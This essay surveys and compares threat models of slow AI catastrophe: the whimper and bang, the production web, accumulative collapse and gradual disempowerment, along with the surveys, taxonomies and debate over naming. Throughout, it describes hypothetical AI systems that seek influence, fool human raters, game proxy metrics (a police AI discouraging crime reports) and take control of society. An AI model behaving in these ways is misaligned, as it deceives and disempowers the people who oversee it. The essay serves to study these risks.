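The 30% limit is arbitrary, and there may be no such number in reality. Sienicki and Sienicki use a scale from 0 to 1 for people's influence over civilisation, but they use it only as a rough guide and don't propose a universal threshold. People have sometimes recovered from a very weak position. Women in many countries won the vote without votes to bargain with, but those countries needed their work, especially during the First World War. AI could remove that kind of leverage.

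The limit could also move. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* proposes a "reversibility threshold", after which rebuilding human expertise costs so much compared with using AI that no institution has a good reason to do it. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves and how much work institutions have delegated to it. In the toy model, if the influence needed for a reversal started at 30% and rose by two percentage points a year, people's influence would fall below that level after about seven and a half years instead of 11.4.

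Skills may also take much longer to recover than to lose. *The enrichment paradox* compares people who depend on AI to *Buchnera aphidicola*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids and has lost about 87% of its ancestral genome over more than 200 million years. The comparison is too pessimistic because, unlike a bacterium with a missing gene, an engineer can look up a lost skill in an old manual. The paper recommends regular practice without AI, much as American aviation regulators already encourage pilots to fly by hand more often.

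It's less clear what would make the whimper permanent. According to one analysis, competition is a factor, since institutions may feel pressure to use AI with bad proxies even when this is against humanity's long-term interest. A critic replied that bad proxies alone wouldn't make the whimper permanent, because people could fix AI that didn't seek power. For example, YouTube's recommendation algorithm began by maximising clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from viewers' feedback. This is encouraging, although viewers' feedback is also a proxy. The critic's argument also doesn't cover AI that seeks influence, which Christiano thinks could quickly become very hard to get rid of.

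### Waiting for a shock

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis needs a different toy model. Suppose a society starts with 100 points of resilience and loses 5 points a year:

resilience after t years = 100 − 5t

It collapses if a shock is bigger than its remaining resilience. In year 5 it has 75 points, so it can absorb a shock of 40. In year 13 it has 35 points, so the same shock makes it collapse.

Resilience falls to 40 in year 12, but people can still recover. In year 13 they could install backup generators and train hospital staff to work without AI. If this added 10 points, resilience would be 45, enough to survive the shock. In this model it becomes too late only when the shock arrives, so how long people have depends partly on luck. If there is a 10% chance of such a shock each year, there is a 43% chance that none will occur in the eight years from year 13 to year 20.

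Declining resilience may be harder to see than declining influence. A statistics agency could publish labour's share of income every year, but nobody knows how well a power grid would cope with an attack until one happens or someone runs a realistic test. A society that has handled many small shocks may also feel safer than it is.

Some losses of influence also stay hidden until someone tests them. Voters can't be sure that elections still matter until they vote for something that powerful companies oppose. In Christiano's bloodless version of the bang, military leaders discover that they have lost control only when they issue an order and nothing happens.

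Kasirzadeh's accumulative collapse is much more like the bang than the whimper. In both, society becomes dependent on fragile automation, and then a shock sets off a chain of failures that frightened people make worse. Kasirzadeh's trigger is a cyberattack, which Christiano also lists as a possible trigger. He expects an unrecoverable catastrophe to happen during a war or other crisis, because that is likely to be when society is first too weak to recover. The whimper involves no such shock, and people may be getting richer while they lose control.

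The main difference is that influence-seeking systems in the bang stop cooperating once they give more weight to how much influence they will have after a collapse, whereas the hospital systems in the MISTER scenario malfunction. Better engineering could prevent a malfunction, but it might only help an influence-seeking system survive the collapse.

### Disempowerment spirals

Both toy models assume a steady decline. In practice, a loss of power could speed up because it makes people less able to prevent further losses. Some researchers call this feedback loop a "disempowerment spiral". For example, when a gang is taking over a city, it intimidates witnesses and bribes police officers, so each crime makes the next one harder to punish. The city may pass the point of no return long before the gang controls everything.

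A threat can weaken people's ability to understand the problem, to act on what they know, or to act together. The whimper mainly affects understanding, because AI systems produce reassuring results that people can't check. In the production web, people can't act together while competition pushes every company to automate, and later they can't act at all because the facilities are too well defended. In Kasirzadeh's account, disinformation destroys the trust people would need to cooperate after the blackouts.

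Even an attempt to protect people can contribute to the decline. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution creates a formal way to object to AI decisions. Because the institution seems to take objections seriously, the public lets it delegate more to AI. A benefits office might allow appeals against its AI, reject nearly all of them, and then cite the appeals process as a reason to automate the courts. The appeals process could also work as intended, and one way to tell would be to count how often an appeal changes the result.

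Disempowerment spirals help explain why people wouldn't stop a slow catastrophe. But the researchers who proposed the idea admit that they have no tight argument for it. They also think most existential risks would involve such a spiral, including a takeover by a misaligned system, which would weaken its opponents as it gathered resources. The presence of a spiral therefore doesn't distinguish slow catastrophes from decisive ones.

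One objection is that societies often fight harder as a threat does more damage. Few people worried about airport security before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and afterwards the American government arguably overreacted. On this view, a slow decline is less dangerous than a sudden strike because it gives people time to notice and respond. This is a good objection to Kasirzadeh's scenario, where people suffer visible harm for years before the collapse. It's weaker against the fast production web, where people get free houses and so don't feel under attack.

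Slow changes can also contain very fast ones. European colonialism lasted for centuries, but Hernán Cortés brought down the Aztec Empire in about two years. A slow handover of work from people to machines could likewise end in a short struggle for control, and historians might reasonably disagree about whether to call the whole process gradual.

### What is left at the end

In an accumulative collapse, power grids fail, hospitals close, and governments can't keep order. In the whimper and in gradual disempowerment, almost everything may keep working, but for purposes other than people's. Kulveit and colleagues imagine an economy that devotes nearly all its activity to AI and builds huge computing facilities for calculations that mean nothing to people. The production web is similar, except that people eventually die because it uses up what they need to live.

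A permanent decline is easier to explain if society keeps working. After a collapse, survivors can rebuild unless something stops them. An economy that runs well without people might prevent recovery, because it would already be using the land and energy people needed and could pay for guards and lawyers to keep control of both. Without a collapse, there would also be no agreed moment to start rebuilding.

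Preparing for one of these outcomes might do little about the other. Backup generators and printed manuals would be useful after a collapse, but they wouldn't give people a say in an economy that was still running.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines humanity's control as its collective ability to set and reset the goals that determine its future. This ability comes from billions of people and many institutions, with nobody in charge, and people can lose it through a long series of sensible decisions to delegate. On this definition, people could get what they asked for and still lose control. Suppose one generation tells its AI systems to keep everyone as safe as possible, but the next would accept more danger for more freedom. If the systems keep following the old instruction and nobody can change it, humanity has lost control even though everyone is safe.

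### Does lost influence count as an existential catastrophe?

A critique from February 2024 argued that the two parts of Christiano's story together have less than a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe. The critic assumed that no AI system in the story could take over by itself, because a system with that ability would probably do so before the story unfolded. Each system would run only a small part of the world, probably less than 1%. The systems would have different goals, and companies would introduce them years apart, so they wouldn't all fail together or in the same direction. The critic added that some isolated tribes don't depend on modern technology, and that Europe recovered from the fall of Rome in about a thousand years.

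The critic disputed Critch's scenario of oxygen loss, but attributed it to Christiano. The critic thought that a company that used too much oxygen would face public outrage and lawsuits long before anyone suffocated. One reader replied that this is true only at the beginning. The reader expected that once people have lost control of the media and the government, AI systems will decide among themselves how much oxygen to use, and human opinion will matter only if some of those systems care about it. Another reader put the chance of extinction at around 90%, because people have wiped out many species without planning to.

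The critic then accepted that Christiano probably had more powerful AI in mind, and became less confident about putting an upper limit on the risk. But the critic still expected AI systems to keep one another in check. If an AI chief executive used too much oxygen, an AI journalist would report it and an AI policymaker would forbid it. This is reasonable if the journalist is trying to inform people. In the whimper, though, the journalist's employer judges it by a measure such as readership, and it may find an easier way to attract readers than investigating a chief executive.

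A third reader objected that the critic had overlooked a future in which people survive in bad conditions they can no longer change. The critic replied that if every imperfect society counted, the definition would cover everything that could go wrong. That isn't a good answer, because the critic's own definition included permanent dystopia, which applies only to societies that are terrible and can never improve.

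The harder case is a future in which people permanently lose their influence but live well. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* argues that this is a likely result if AI development continues on its current path and soon leads to AGI. Superintelligent AI would have no use for people, so it would have no reason to exploit them as farmers exploit animals. Keeping them alive and comfortable would take a tiny share of its resources, and even slight goodwill, perhaps learned from human writing, might be enough for it to do so. But people would get only a tiny fraction of the roughly four billion galaxies that a civilisation from Earth could reach.

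Some readers doubted that slight goodwill would be enough. AI systems that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors could leave a gap that let enough light through to the Earth. They would give up about the same share of the Sun's light as a billionaire gives up of a fortune by giving away a few dollars, but most people have never received even that from a billionaire. Another reader pointed out that people do spend some money protecting endangered species, and that a similar effort by AI would be enough to save humanity. Both comparisons suggest that survival would depend on what AI systems happened to care about, since people would have nothing to offer in return.

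Whether this comfortable future is an existential catastrophe depends on how much the lost resources matter. To apply Greaves's definition, suppose the future is worth 100 if people keep control and nothing if they die out. If value rises in proportion to resources and people keep 1% of them, the future is worth 1, and the 99% loss is a catastrophe on any reasonable threshold. But if a good life for everyone on Earth is worth 90 and the galaxies add only 10, the loss is at most 10%, which isn't a catastrophe even with a threshold of 50%. This calculation assumes that nothing the AI systems do with the galaxies has any value.

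Kulveit and colleagues would still say that humanity had lost its potential, because they treat control as part of what makes the future good. Someone who cares only about how well people live might see no catastrophe in the same future. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that a value judgment is unavoidable, since someone has to decide which kinds of influence matter and whose influence counts.

*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also argues that most debates about how soon to build AGI use the wrong timescale. Galaxies will last for billions of years, so humanity would lose very little of them by waiting a thousand years to build superintelligence safely, but could lose nearly all of them by hurrying. The argument is much less attractive to people alive now, some of whom hope that AI will cure their diseases.

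## How surveys and taxonomies have grouped these scenarios

If the four names refer to one phenomenon, researchers who classify AI catastrophes should tend to group them together. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, ac and jonasschuett, 2021), published in June 2021, reports the results of an August 2020 survey of experts on which kind of AI catastrophe they thought most likely. At the time of the survey, Christiano's was the only one of the four accounts that had been published.

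They wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that an existential catastrophe due to AI had happened, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios was the one that occurred:

- **Superintelligence:** a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- **The bang:** developers accidentally train many AI systems to seek influence. The systems later fail catastrophically, and people die out or lose all influence over the future.
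- **The whimper:** AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of the ones people care about, and people permanently lose "some influence over the future".
- **War:** developments in AI worsen a war between people, who then cause the catastrophe deliberately, for example with nuclear weapons.
- **Misuse:** someone intentionally uses AI to cause the catastrophe outside such a war.
- **Other scenarios.**

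The median answers for the five named scenarios were between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for other scenarios was 20%. The whimper's median was therefore close to that of superintelligence, which researchers had examined in far more detail.

Respondents disagreed a lot despite the similar medians. For every scenario, at least one person gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. The average distance from the mean was between 9 and 18 percentage points, depending on the scenario. It would have been about 28 points if respondents had split into six equal groups, each certain of a different answer. The median respondent rated their confidence at 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as a probability estimate for a fair die).

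These are the views of 75 people in 2020, many of whom have probably changed their minds since. The survey's wording still shows how hard it is to ask about a slow catastrophe on its own.

### What the survey could not separate

Respondents had to exclude from the whimper any case in which superintelligence or the bang also occurred, so the survey measured belief only in a whimper without either. But the two parts of Christiano's story can overlap. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a respondent thought proxies would take over society in 30% of AI catastrophes, and that influence-seeking systems would then bring about the bang in two-thirds of those. The correct answer for the whimper would be 10%, even though the respondent thought it played a part in 30%.

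The survey had no separate option for the other accounts. Critch didn't publish the production web until 31 March 2021, seven months after the survey. A respondent who already feared an economy of automated companies could have chosen the whimper, because production is a kind of proxy, or "other scenarios", because competition was the main problem. Someone who expected a collapse like Kasirzadeh's might have divided it between war, misuse and "other", since her MISTER scenario contains all three. Some respondents described their other scenarios in comments, and most of those scenarios had no public write-up at the time.

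*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* also defined the catastrophe very broadly, counting an existential catastrophe as "due to AI" if people could have avoided it by developing, using or governing AI differently. One reader pointed out that this seems to include a nuclear war in 2050 that a safe, highly capable AI would have prevented if anyone had built it. The organisers had meant to include such cases but agreed that respondents might not have realised this. Another reader complained that the definition combined the danger of too much AI with the danger of too little.

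Clarke checked whether respondents who thought one scenario likely also thought others likely, and found only weak correlations. We can learn little from this, because respondents were dividing up a fixed total, so a higher probability for one scenario left less for the rest. They also skipped any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

A later reader tried to use the results to compare research fields by matching each scenario with the field that would prevent it. Clarke replied that the scenarios overlap and that no field corresponds to exactly one of them. Better cooperation, for example, would probably make both war and catastrophic misalignment less likely. Because one remedy can work against several dangers, it is also hard to tell the four accounts apart by their remedies.

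The median respondent gave a total of 50% to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI takes control: superintelligence, the bang and the whimper. A few months later, Clarke co-wrote a much more careful comparison of such scenarios.

### A milder and a harsher version of the same failure

Clarke and Martin (2021), in *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, compare seven stories, including the whimper, the bang and two of Critch's. They define an AI takeover as a situation in which AI systems make the most consequential decisions about the future, and have goals that are undesirable by human standards. Three variables are enough to tell the stories apart:

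- whether AI's abilities jump suddenly
- whether one system takes over or many do
- what misaligned goals the systems have, and how they came to have them

The whimper and the production web are the same on the first two variables, since in both progress is gradual and many systems share control. They are also similar on the third, because in both the AI learns the goal its developers trained it on, and that goal is wrong. Clarke and Martin think the main difference is how wrong the goal is.

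They compare the training goal to a window through which an AI system sees the world. In the whimper the window is large, because developers reward systems for good results on many measures and for approval from people, so the world has to look good in many ways at once. In the production web the window shows little except output, so a system that uses up the oxygen can still get a perfect score.

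Clarke and Martin think there might be an even chance that the systems in the whimper leave some people alone, because killing everyone without affecting any of the measures would be very difficult. They see extinction as the only likely outcome of the production web. People should also lose control sooner in the production web, since the machines don't need to make things look good, and they should see more serious accidents beforehand. Competition then has to be stronger to explain why nobody stops after the accidents.

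This neatly puts the two accounts on one scale, but it depends on a particular reading of Critch. He wrote that the companies' objective "could loosely be described as" maximising production, and Clarke and Martin treat this as the goal the developers trained into the software. When Christiano asked why a company loyal to its shareholders would have such a goal, he guessed that the phrase only loosely described how many systems behave together. On that reading, no system needs to have production as its goal, and the production web isn't simply a more severe version of the whimper.

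If the definition of takeover requires AI systems with undesirable goals, the list also can't include a catastrophe with perfectly loyal AI. Gradual disempowerment would qualify only in the versions where the AI is misaligned, which are the ones Davidson finds most convincing.

Clarke and Martin also separate the fast and slow versions of the production web, which Critch wanted to keep together. They group the fast version, which they call the "flash economy", with the sudden takeovers, as a variant of the superintelligence story with several systems instead of one. Critch would say that the same process causes the catastrophe at either speed. The split makes sense for someone who wants to know how much warning people will get, but someone looking for the underlying cause has good reason to keep the versions together.

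### Why people keep using dangerous machines

SammyDMartin and Clarke (2021) introduce the comparison in *How plausible are AI Takeover scenarios?* and a second post, "Investigating AI Takeover Scenarios", which examines what would have to be true of the world for each story to happen. A sudden takeover requires an AI that can seize power from a very weak starting position. A slow one hardly requires this, and in the whimper the AI systems don't need to seize anything, because people keep giving them more responsibility. But a slow takeover needs an explanation of why people keep doing this for years despite the warning signs.

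People can hold back when a technology is dangerous enough, as nuclear-armed states have by not using their weapons in every war where it might have given them a temporary advantage. But people kept burning fossil fuels after the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared in the 1960s. The slow accounts assume that AI will be more like fossil fuels, with large, immediate profits and damage that arrives late or falls on other people.

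The whimper and the production web also both assume that repairs work for a while and then stop working. The danger is that each successful repair persuades people to trust the machines with more. There would be no catastrophe if people could fix every fault as it appeared, and if they couldn't fix any, AI would cause so many early accidents that people might refuse to use it. This shared assumption is more informative than the slowness of the two scenarios, because it would also explain how the decline could continue for so long.

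The ratings themselves are less reliable. In their first post, Clarke and Martin thought Christiano's 2021 story required somewhat stronger competition or somewhat faster AI progress than the whimper, because people see more accidents and still don't stop. In their second, they thought competition was weaker in the 2021 story, because people put so much effort into repairs. Both interpretations are reasonable, and the stories probably don't contain enough detail to rank them so finely.

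By changing their assumptions, the two also invented new scenarios. One closely resembles the hypothesis Kasirzadeh published more than two years later. In this scenario, "compounding disasters", an AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies, trust collapses, and autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can destroy the weapons. The damage builds up faster than people can repair it. But the scenario ends with AI systems taking over a weakened world, as in Christiano's bang, whereas Kasirzadeh's ends with the collapse.

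Another of the new scenarios is closer to Critch's flash war. Countries give control of their armies to AI systems that represent their operators' goals well but misjudge one another, and the systems commit themselves to wars that nobody can call off. Clarke and Martin designed the scenario around intent-aligned AI, but they count this last step as a failure of intent alignment, since an aligned system would stand down when told to.

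### The DeepMind review of 2022

In November 2022, DeepMind researchers published "Clarifying AI X-risk", which summarizes their review of existing accounts of AI catastrophe, and the longer "Threat Model Literature Review". They sorted the accounts by what goes wrong in training and by how this leads to catastrophe. Both pieces are in the collection *DeepMind Alignment Team on Threat Models and Plans* (Vika, 2022).

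They distinguish two technical causes. In specification gaming, developers reward the wrong behaviour, as when the mayor's police AI gets a high score for discouraging victims from reporting crimes. In goal misgeneralisation, the rewards are right but the AI learns the wrong lesson from them. If developers had trained the police AI only in cities where victims reported every crime, and had rewarded it for real reductions in crime, it might still have learned to reduce reports, and nobody would have noticed until it was used in a city where victims could be discouraged from reporting.

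The team also distinguished two paths to catastrophe. Either a misaligned system seeks power, or many systems that people depend on and can't easily stop using interact in complicated ways. The team grouped Christiano's whimper with Critch's production web, with specification gaming as the cause and interacting systems as the path. They are the only accounts in the review with this combination. Christiano's bang, the second half of the same post, is on the power-seeking path.

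This is the strongest support in any of the older classifications for treating the whimper and the production web as one phenomenon, but it isn't very strong. The team said it hadn't analysed the interacting-systems path in much depth. The review covered only accounts in which the main source of risk was technical, and most of those were about power-seeking, so these two may have been grouped together only because both differ from the rest. Christiano also later described the catastrophic versions of the whimper as "misaligned power-seeking", which would move them to the other path, away from Critch's production web.

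*Cheat sheet of AI X-risk*, written during an internship at EffiSciences, argues that the classification is inadequate because some of the accounts need finer distinctions between technical causes.

One reader thought the whimper was the most likely failure and was surprised that the team put so much weight on AI that schemes for power. The reader argued that developers already train AI on ratings from people, which rewards any answer that fools the rater, whether or not the AI intends to deceive. In the reader's view, the whimper needs fewer assumptions, so it should be more probable. One of the team answered that the story with the fewest assumptions is "doom happens", which doesn't help anyone looking for a solution. He guessed that if misaligned AI did cause an existential catastrophe, the odds were about 20 to 1 that it would involve explicit deception, which leaves a little under 5%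 for catastrophes without it.

Someone else asked why an AI that merely fooled its raters would threaten humanity if it did not want power. The first reader answered that companies will let AI run most of the world because it is profitable, and that companies whose AI deceives people in ways that gain power will tend to earn more. The market therefore selects for behaviour that gains power, even if no AI wants it. This answer makes the whimper much more like the production web, and it is probably a better argument for grouping them than anything in the classification.

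### What the authors say about each other

A commenter on Critch's post suggested that the production web and the whimper were basically the same threat. In both, people use AI systems whose goals look good in the short run but turn out badly once the systems are very capable. The commenter thought Critch and Christiano agreed on this and disagreed mainly about what researchers should work on.

Critch and Christiano seem to have a larger disagreement about how misaligned the individual parts of the production web are. Describing the web in Christiano's terms, Critch wrote that the whole is misaligned with human culture, while each part is aligned well enough with the people who deal with it that they let it keep running. Christiano thinks the parts are badly misaligned too. If he is right, a good enough inspection of any one company in the web would reveal the danger, whereas on Critch's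 view an inspector could approve every company one at a time and still miss it.

Kulveit and colleagues discuss all three earlier accounts but claim a match with only one. They write that one of the societal-scale risks in Critch and Russell's taxonomy "matches ours", and quote its description of companies that automate, prefer to trade with each other and eventually stop needing people. This is the production web story, so the match covers only part of the taxonomy's "diffusion of responsibility" category, which also includes the flash crash. The comparison is not entirely an outside opinion, since David Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, wrote a long report on existential risk with Critch in 2020.

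The production web ends in extinction or a war with the companies, while the catastrophe Kulveit and colleagues describe can leave everyone alive and well fed. Culture and the state also play small parts in the production web, but Kulveit and colleagues give them as much attention as the economy. One could reasonably describe the production web as the economic part of gradual disempowerment, taken to its worst outcome.

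They treat Kasirzadeh differently, listing her hypothesis among the philosophical works, next to Bostrom's whimper. They quote her description of a triggering event and an irreversible collapse but don't say that it resembles their own thesis. That omission seems right, because their thesis requires neither a triggering event nor an irreversible collapse.

Kulveit and colleagues list Christiano among the AI researchers and describe him as someone who thinks sudden disempowerment is unlikely and expects a "slow-rolling catastrophe" instead. This is a fair summary of his whimper scenario, but a poor one of the bang, in which people lose control suddenly after a long build-up. They quote his warning about "sudden breakdowns" but don't explain that it belongs to a separate part of his story.

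### Newer classifications

The research group AI Impacts treats destructive competition as a distinct scenario, in which AI intensifies competition and the behaviours that survive best spread, even if everyone dislikes the result. The production web would fit this scenario. In a separate list of arguments, AI Impacts names Christiano, Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as people who probably accept that competent AI systems with bad goals will come to control the future. Grouping by argument therefore puts Christiano closer to the best-known advocates of the decisive view than to Critch.

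Legg, Goodman and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind sort severe harms from highly capable AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. Their co-author Dafoe helped introduce the idea of structural risk. The whimper would mostly count as misalignment, while the production web and gradual disempowerment would be structural if the AI did what its operators wanted. Kasirzadeh's scenario wouldn't fit in any one category, because the criminals misuse AI, the hospital systems make mistakes and the job losses are structural. She would probably see this as an example of the risk fragmentation she criticizes. Legg and colleagues concentrate on technical answers to misuse and misalignment, so they give the structural accounts less attention.

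The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of experts writes for governments, makes a similar division but uses none of the four names for its main categories. The January 2025 edition distinguishes "active" loss of control, in which AI systems undermine human control, from "passive" loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions and stop checking them. The 2026 edition puts loss of control under malfunctions and the effects of AI on jobs and human autonomy under systemic risks, so material relevant to gradual disempowerment appears under both.

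Other recent work combines accounts that these classifications separate. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* and *Why do we need social singularity?* both group accumulative collapse with gradual disempowerment, although neither Kasirzadeh nor Kulveit and colleagues claim that the two are so closely related.

*AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, sorts futures by how people survive. Its argument for the danger has two premises, that AI will become extremely powerful and that it will then destroy humanity. Each survival story makes one of the premises false, so the classification doesn't depend on whether the destruction would be fast or slow. This helps in estimating the total risk, but it can't show whether the slow accounts differ from one another. General surveys have the same limitation. AI Impacts found that the median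 machine learning researcher seemed to put the risk of extinction from human-level AI at 5–10%, and notes that this figure isn't tied to any specific scenario.

The authors made the groupings below themselves. No source in the table groups all four accounts together, and the pairings vary with the purpose of the classification.

| Classification | Basis for sorting | Accounts grouped together |
|---|---|---|
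| Clarke and colleagues, survey of 2020 | Separate options for respondents | None |
| Clarke and Martin, 2021 | Speed, number of systems in control, type of misalignment | The whimper and the slow production web |
| Vika and DeepMind colleagues, 2022 | Technical cause and path to catastrophe | The whimper and the production web |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Similarity to their own thesis | Gradual disempowerment and the production web |
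| *Dimensional Characterization*, 2025 | How people lose control | Accumulative collapse and gradual disempowerment |
| AI Impacts, undated | Type of argument | Christiano's view and Bostrom's |

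## The dispute over using "gradual disempowerment" as a general name

People who discuss AI risk increasingly call any slow loss of human control "gradual disempowerment", which groups all four accounts together even though none of these classifications does. The phrase began as the title of one paper, and researchers have since argued about whether it should keep its original meaning and whether the wider use does any harm.

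### From a title to a category

Kulveit and colleagues themselves helped encourage the wider use. The abstract of *Position*, the version they presented in July 2025, describes gradual disempowerment as a "concept" and contrasts it with abrupt takeover. Someone who read only the abstract could reasonably conclude that any takeover that isn't abrupt counts as gradual disempowerment.

By 30 July 2025, the phrase already covered a class of scenarios. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025), published that day, described a small but growing literature on "Gradual Disempowerment" threat models, or accounts of how a particular harm could come about. In these models, people lose power as AI becomes part of politics, the economy and culture. Competition and influence-seeking drive the process, and no dominant system has to take over deliberately. Critch's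 production web fits this description, and so does most of Christiano's whimper.

The claim became stronger as the term spread. In the introduction to his interview with Duvenaud, recorded on 21 August 2025, Wiblin wrote that, according to the paper, AI able to do all human work "inevitably leads to" gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues had claimed only that it could.

About a year after the paper appeared, one of its co-authors wrote in *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment* that the term had "entered the lexicon". The Economist and the Guardian had run articles on it, and people outside AI safety seemed to respond to it better than to talk of rogue AI. But the co-author also saw a lot of confusion about what the term meant, including their own. The paper both introduces the concept and argues that gradual disempowerment could happen and be catastrophic,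 and people tend to confuse the two.

The ten ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment show how far the term has stretched. One is that information technology makes institutions run on metrics that leave out much of what matters, which is close to Christiano's argument about proxies. Another is Alexander's Moloch, which Critch's colleagues thought of when he described the production web. A third is the loss of human skills, although the co-author doesn't see why that would necessarily lead to total disempowerment. Kasirzadeh's collapse has no clear counterpart among them. The nearest is the "meta-crisis", the idea that all the crises of the modern world share some underlying causes.

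The list even allows for rogue AI. The co-author thinks one of the most likely outcomes is that competition makes people hand over power and race recklessly towards superintelligence, until a system escapes their control. On this view, a decisive catastrophe could result from gradual disempowerment, so the term wouldn't distinguish slow catastrophes from sudden ones.

A name can also influence which remedies people look for. In discussing the phrase "gradual disempowerment", the co-author compares AI to a button that pays a million dollars each time someone presses it but has a 1% chance of destroying the world. One reader pointed out that if AI systems were pressing such buttons, we would call it a safety problem and try to take away their power. But people are pressing them, and "disempowerment" suggests the solution is to keep those people in power. The reader preferred to speak of "human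 safety problems" and to ask how people could become wiser. Another reader, discussing the same phrase, thought the main danger was an imbalance of power between people, and so didn't object to the theft of AI models if it spread their benefits more widely.

### Greenblatt's proposal to avoid the phrase

In *Consider Tabooing Gradual Disempowerment*, Greenblatt proposed that people stop using the phrase "gradual disempowerment" and say what they mean instead. He thinks writers often use it for any scenario in which people lose power over time, while many readers take it to mean the much more specific thesis of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*. Writers who want the broad meaning could say "disempowerment which is gradual".

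He was particularly worried that people would think there was more agreement than there is. He compared this to a "conflationary alliance", a group that holds together because its members use one word for different things. In a hypothetical survey of 100 researchers, 75 might say they worry about gradual disempowerment. Of those, 30 might expect a few company owners to end up with all the power, 25 might expect misaligned AI to gain control slowly, and 20 might think all of humanity could lose power even if every AI were loyal. Three-quarters of the researchers would seem to agree, but only a fifth would accept the claim that makes the paper distinctive.

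In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson accepts that ordinary citizens could lose power this way, but not that everyone would. He is more worried about coups carried out with AI. A survey could therefore count him as a supporter or a critic, depending on how it worded the question.

One reader replied to Greenblatt that people will take "gradual disempowerment" literally anyway, to mean any disempowerment that is gradual, much as many people now use "infohazard" differently from the way Yudkowsky did. This prediction is probably right, and if it is, the paper's own thesis will need a new name.

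One reader objected that clarification never ends. Someone might think "gradual" means more than ten years when the writer thought five was enough, or that "disempowerment" means complete disempowerment when the writer meant a significant amount. The reader thought writers could just explain themselves when confusion arose. Many people might also turn "disempowerment which is gradual" back into "gradual disempowerment". Greenblatt accepted that communication would always be imperfect, but thought this misunderstanding might be unusually large.

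His argument is stronger, because ambiguity about whether a decline requires misaligned AI matters more than ambiguity about whether it takes five years or ten. The timing affects how urgent the problem is, but the role of misaligned AI affects what anyone should do about it, and a writer can clarify that role in half a sentence.

### Rival labels

Greenblatt has used the phrase loosely himself. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he treats it as interchangeable with the "intelligence curse", the idea that AI could do to governments what oil has done to rentier states. He proposes making AI developers give other companies deep access to their models, so that those companies can adapt and align the models for different customers. This would spread control over AI without releasing the models to everyone.

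That remedy suits the intelligence curse, where a few people control the most valuable resource, but it would do less about the cultural part of the problem Kulveit and colleagues describe. If a hundred companies instead of one could adapt the same model, they might compete even harder to make the most addictive version. The two names overlap, but someone who treated them as synonyms could think a remedy for part of the problem would fix all of it.

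*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* uses another label, the "Phase 2 problem", for what could still go wrong after people have solved alignment in the first phase. According to the paper, people are likely to hand AI more and more power voluntarily, and are unlikely to survive for long afterwards. The label is less memorable than "gradual disempowerment", but it makes clear that the AI does what its users and developers want. It would therefore exclude Christiano's whimper, which the literal meaning of "gradual disempowerment" includes.

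Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, suggested "inexorable disempowerment" during a call about the associations of the word "gradual". This would shift attention from how fast the process is to how hard it is to stop, which matters more in deciding whether it is an existential catastrophe. It would also suit the fast production web, in which people lose control within two years. But "inexorable" suggests nothing can be done, and Kulveit and colleagues devote much of their paper to things that might help.

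### Ngo's prediction and the Vox article

Ngo was more concerned that people would misuse the phrase. He thinks many of Christiano's writings were valuable corrections to Yudkowsky's view of AI risk, but that they also gave people, especially inside AI companies, intellectual cover to do "AI safety" work that doesn't even try to deal with much more powerful systems. He predicted that people would use "gradual disempowerment" in a similar way. Someone uncomfortable with talk of AI takeover could adopt the milder phrase and still count as part of the AI safety community when it suited them.

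Ngo's precedent was a Vox article by Dylan Matthews, headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier." It was about *What failure looks like*, which Christiano had published on 17 March 2019. Ngo had the impression that both Christiano and Vox wanted to distance themselves from Yudkowsky's scenarios. In his account, Christiano chose words that played down things like robot armies, and Vox then misread Christiano and played them down further.

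The misreading came largely from the word "influence", which Christiano had used for what AI systems might seek. In the article, this became influence over other people, such as a founder persuading investors or a campaigner persuading members of Congress, and the conclusion was that machine learning would produce programs that were extremely good at it. When Shulman pointed this out, Christiano agreed that the article was mistaken and said he should change the word. He had meant it to include control of the military as a central example, and had preferred it to "power" partly because it seemed less likely to start a debate about what power is.

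Christiano thought the Vox article described the whimper better than the bang, which he said "really is more like Terminator". He couldn't tell whether Vox chose its angle because it misunderstood the bang, or described the bang to suit its angle.

The article is good evidence that a mild word can hide a violent scenario from the public. It doesn't show that anyone used the milder version to justify weaker safety work, which is the misuse Ngo predicted. His other example is closer to that. He said Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had defended racing to build AGI by arguing that a slow takeoff is better than a fast one, an idea from the debate about safety.

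### Kulveit's reply and Ngo's concession

Kulveit saw some risk of misuse but said the concern mostly didn't match his experience. He found that gradual disempowerment was not an especially convenient idea for people at AI companies who want to justify work that is useful to their employer. He called the people who preferred not to think about it "a funny coalition". Some expected everyone to die very soon and saw it as a distraction. Others trusted their company to build good AI and wanted to help it win. A third group wished the problem were a neat technical puzzle with no questions about who holds power.

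Ngo answered that he wouldn't expect much misuse yet, because the people using the term at the time were mostly sincere and already took the risk of takeover seriously. He thought the term should be compared with "AI takeover", which was much less comfortable to talk about. The co-author's later remark that the public responds better to "gradual disempowerment" supports this, although a phrase can also be popular because it explains something well. Since both men expected little misuse at first, Kulveit's experience couldn't show whether Ngo was right about what would come later.

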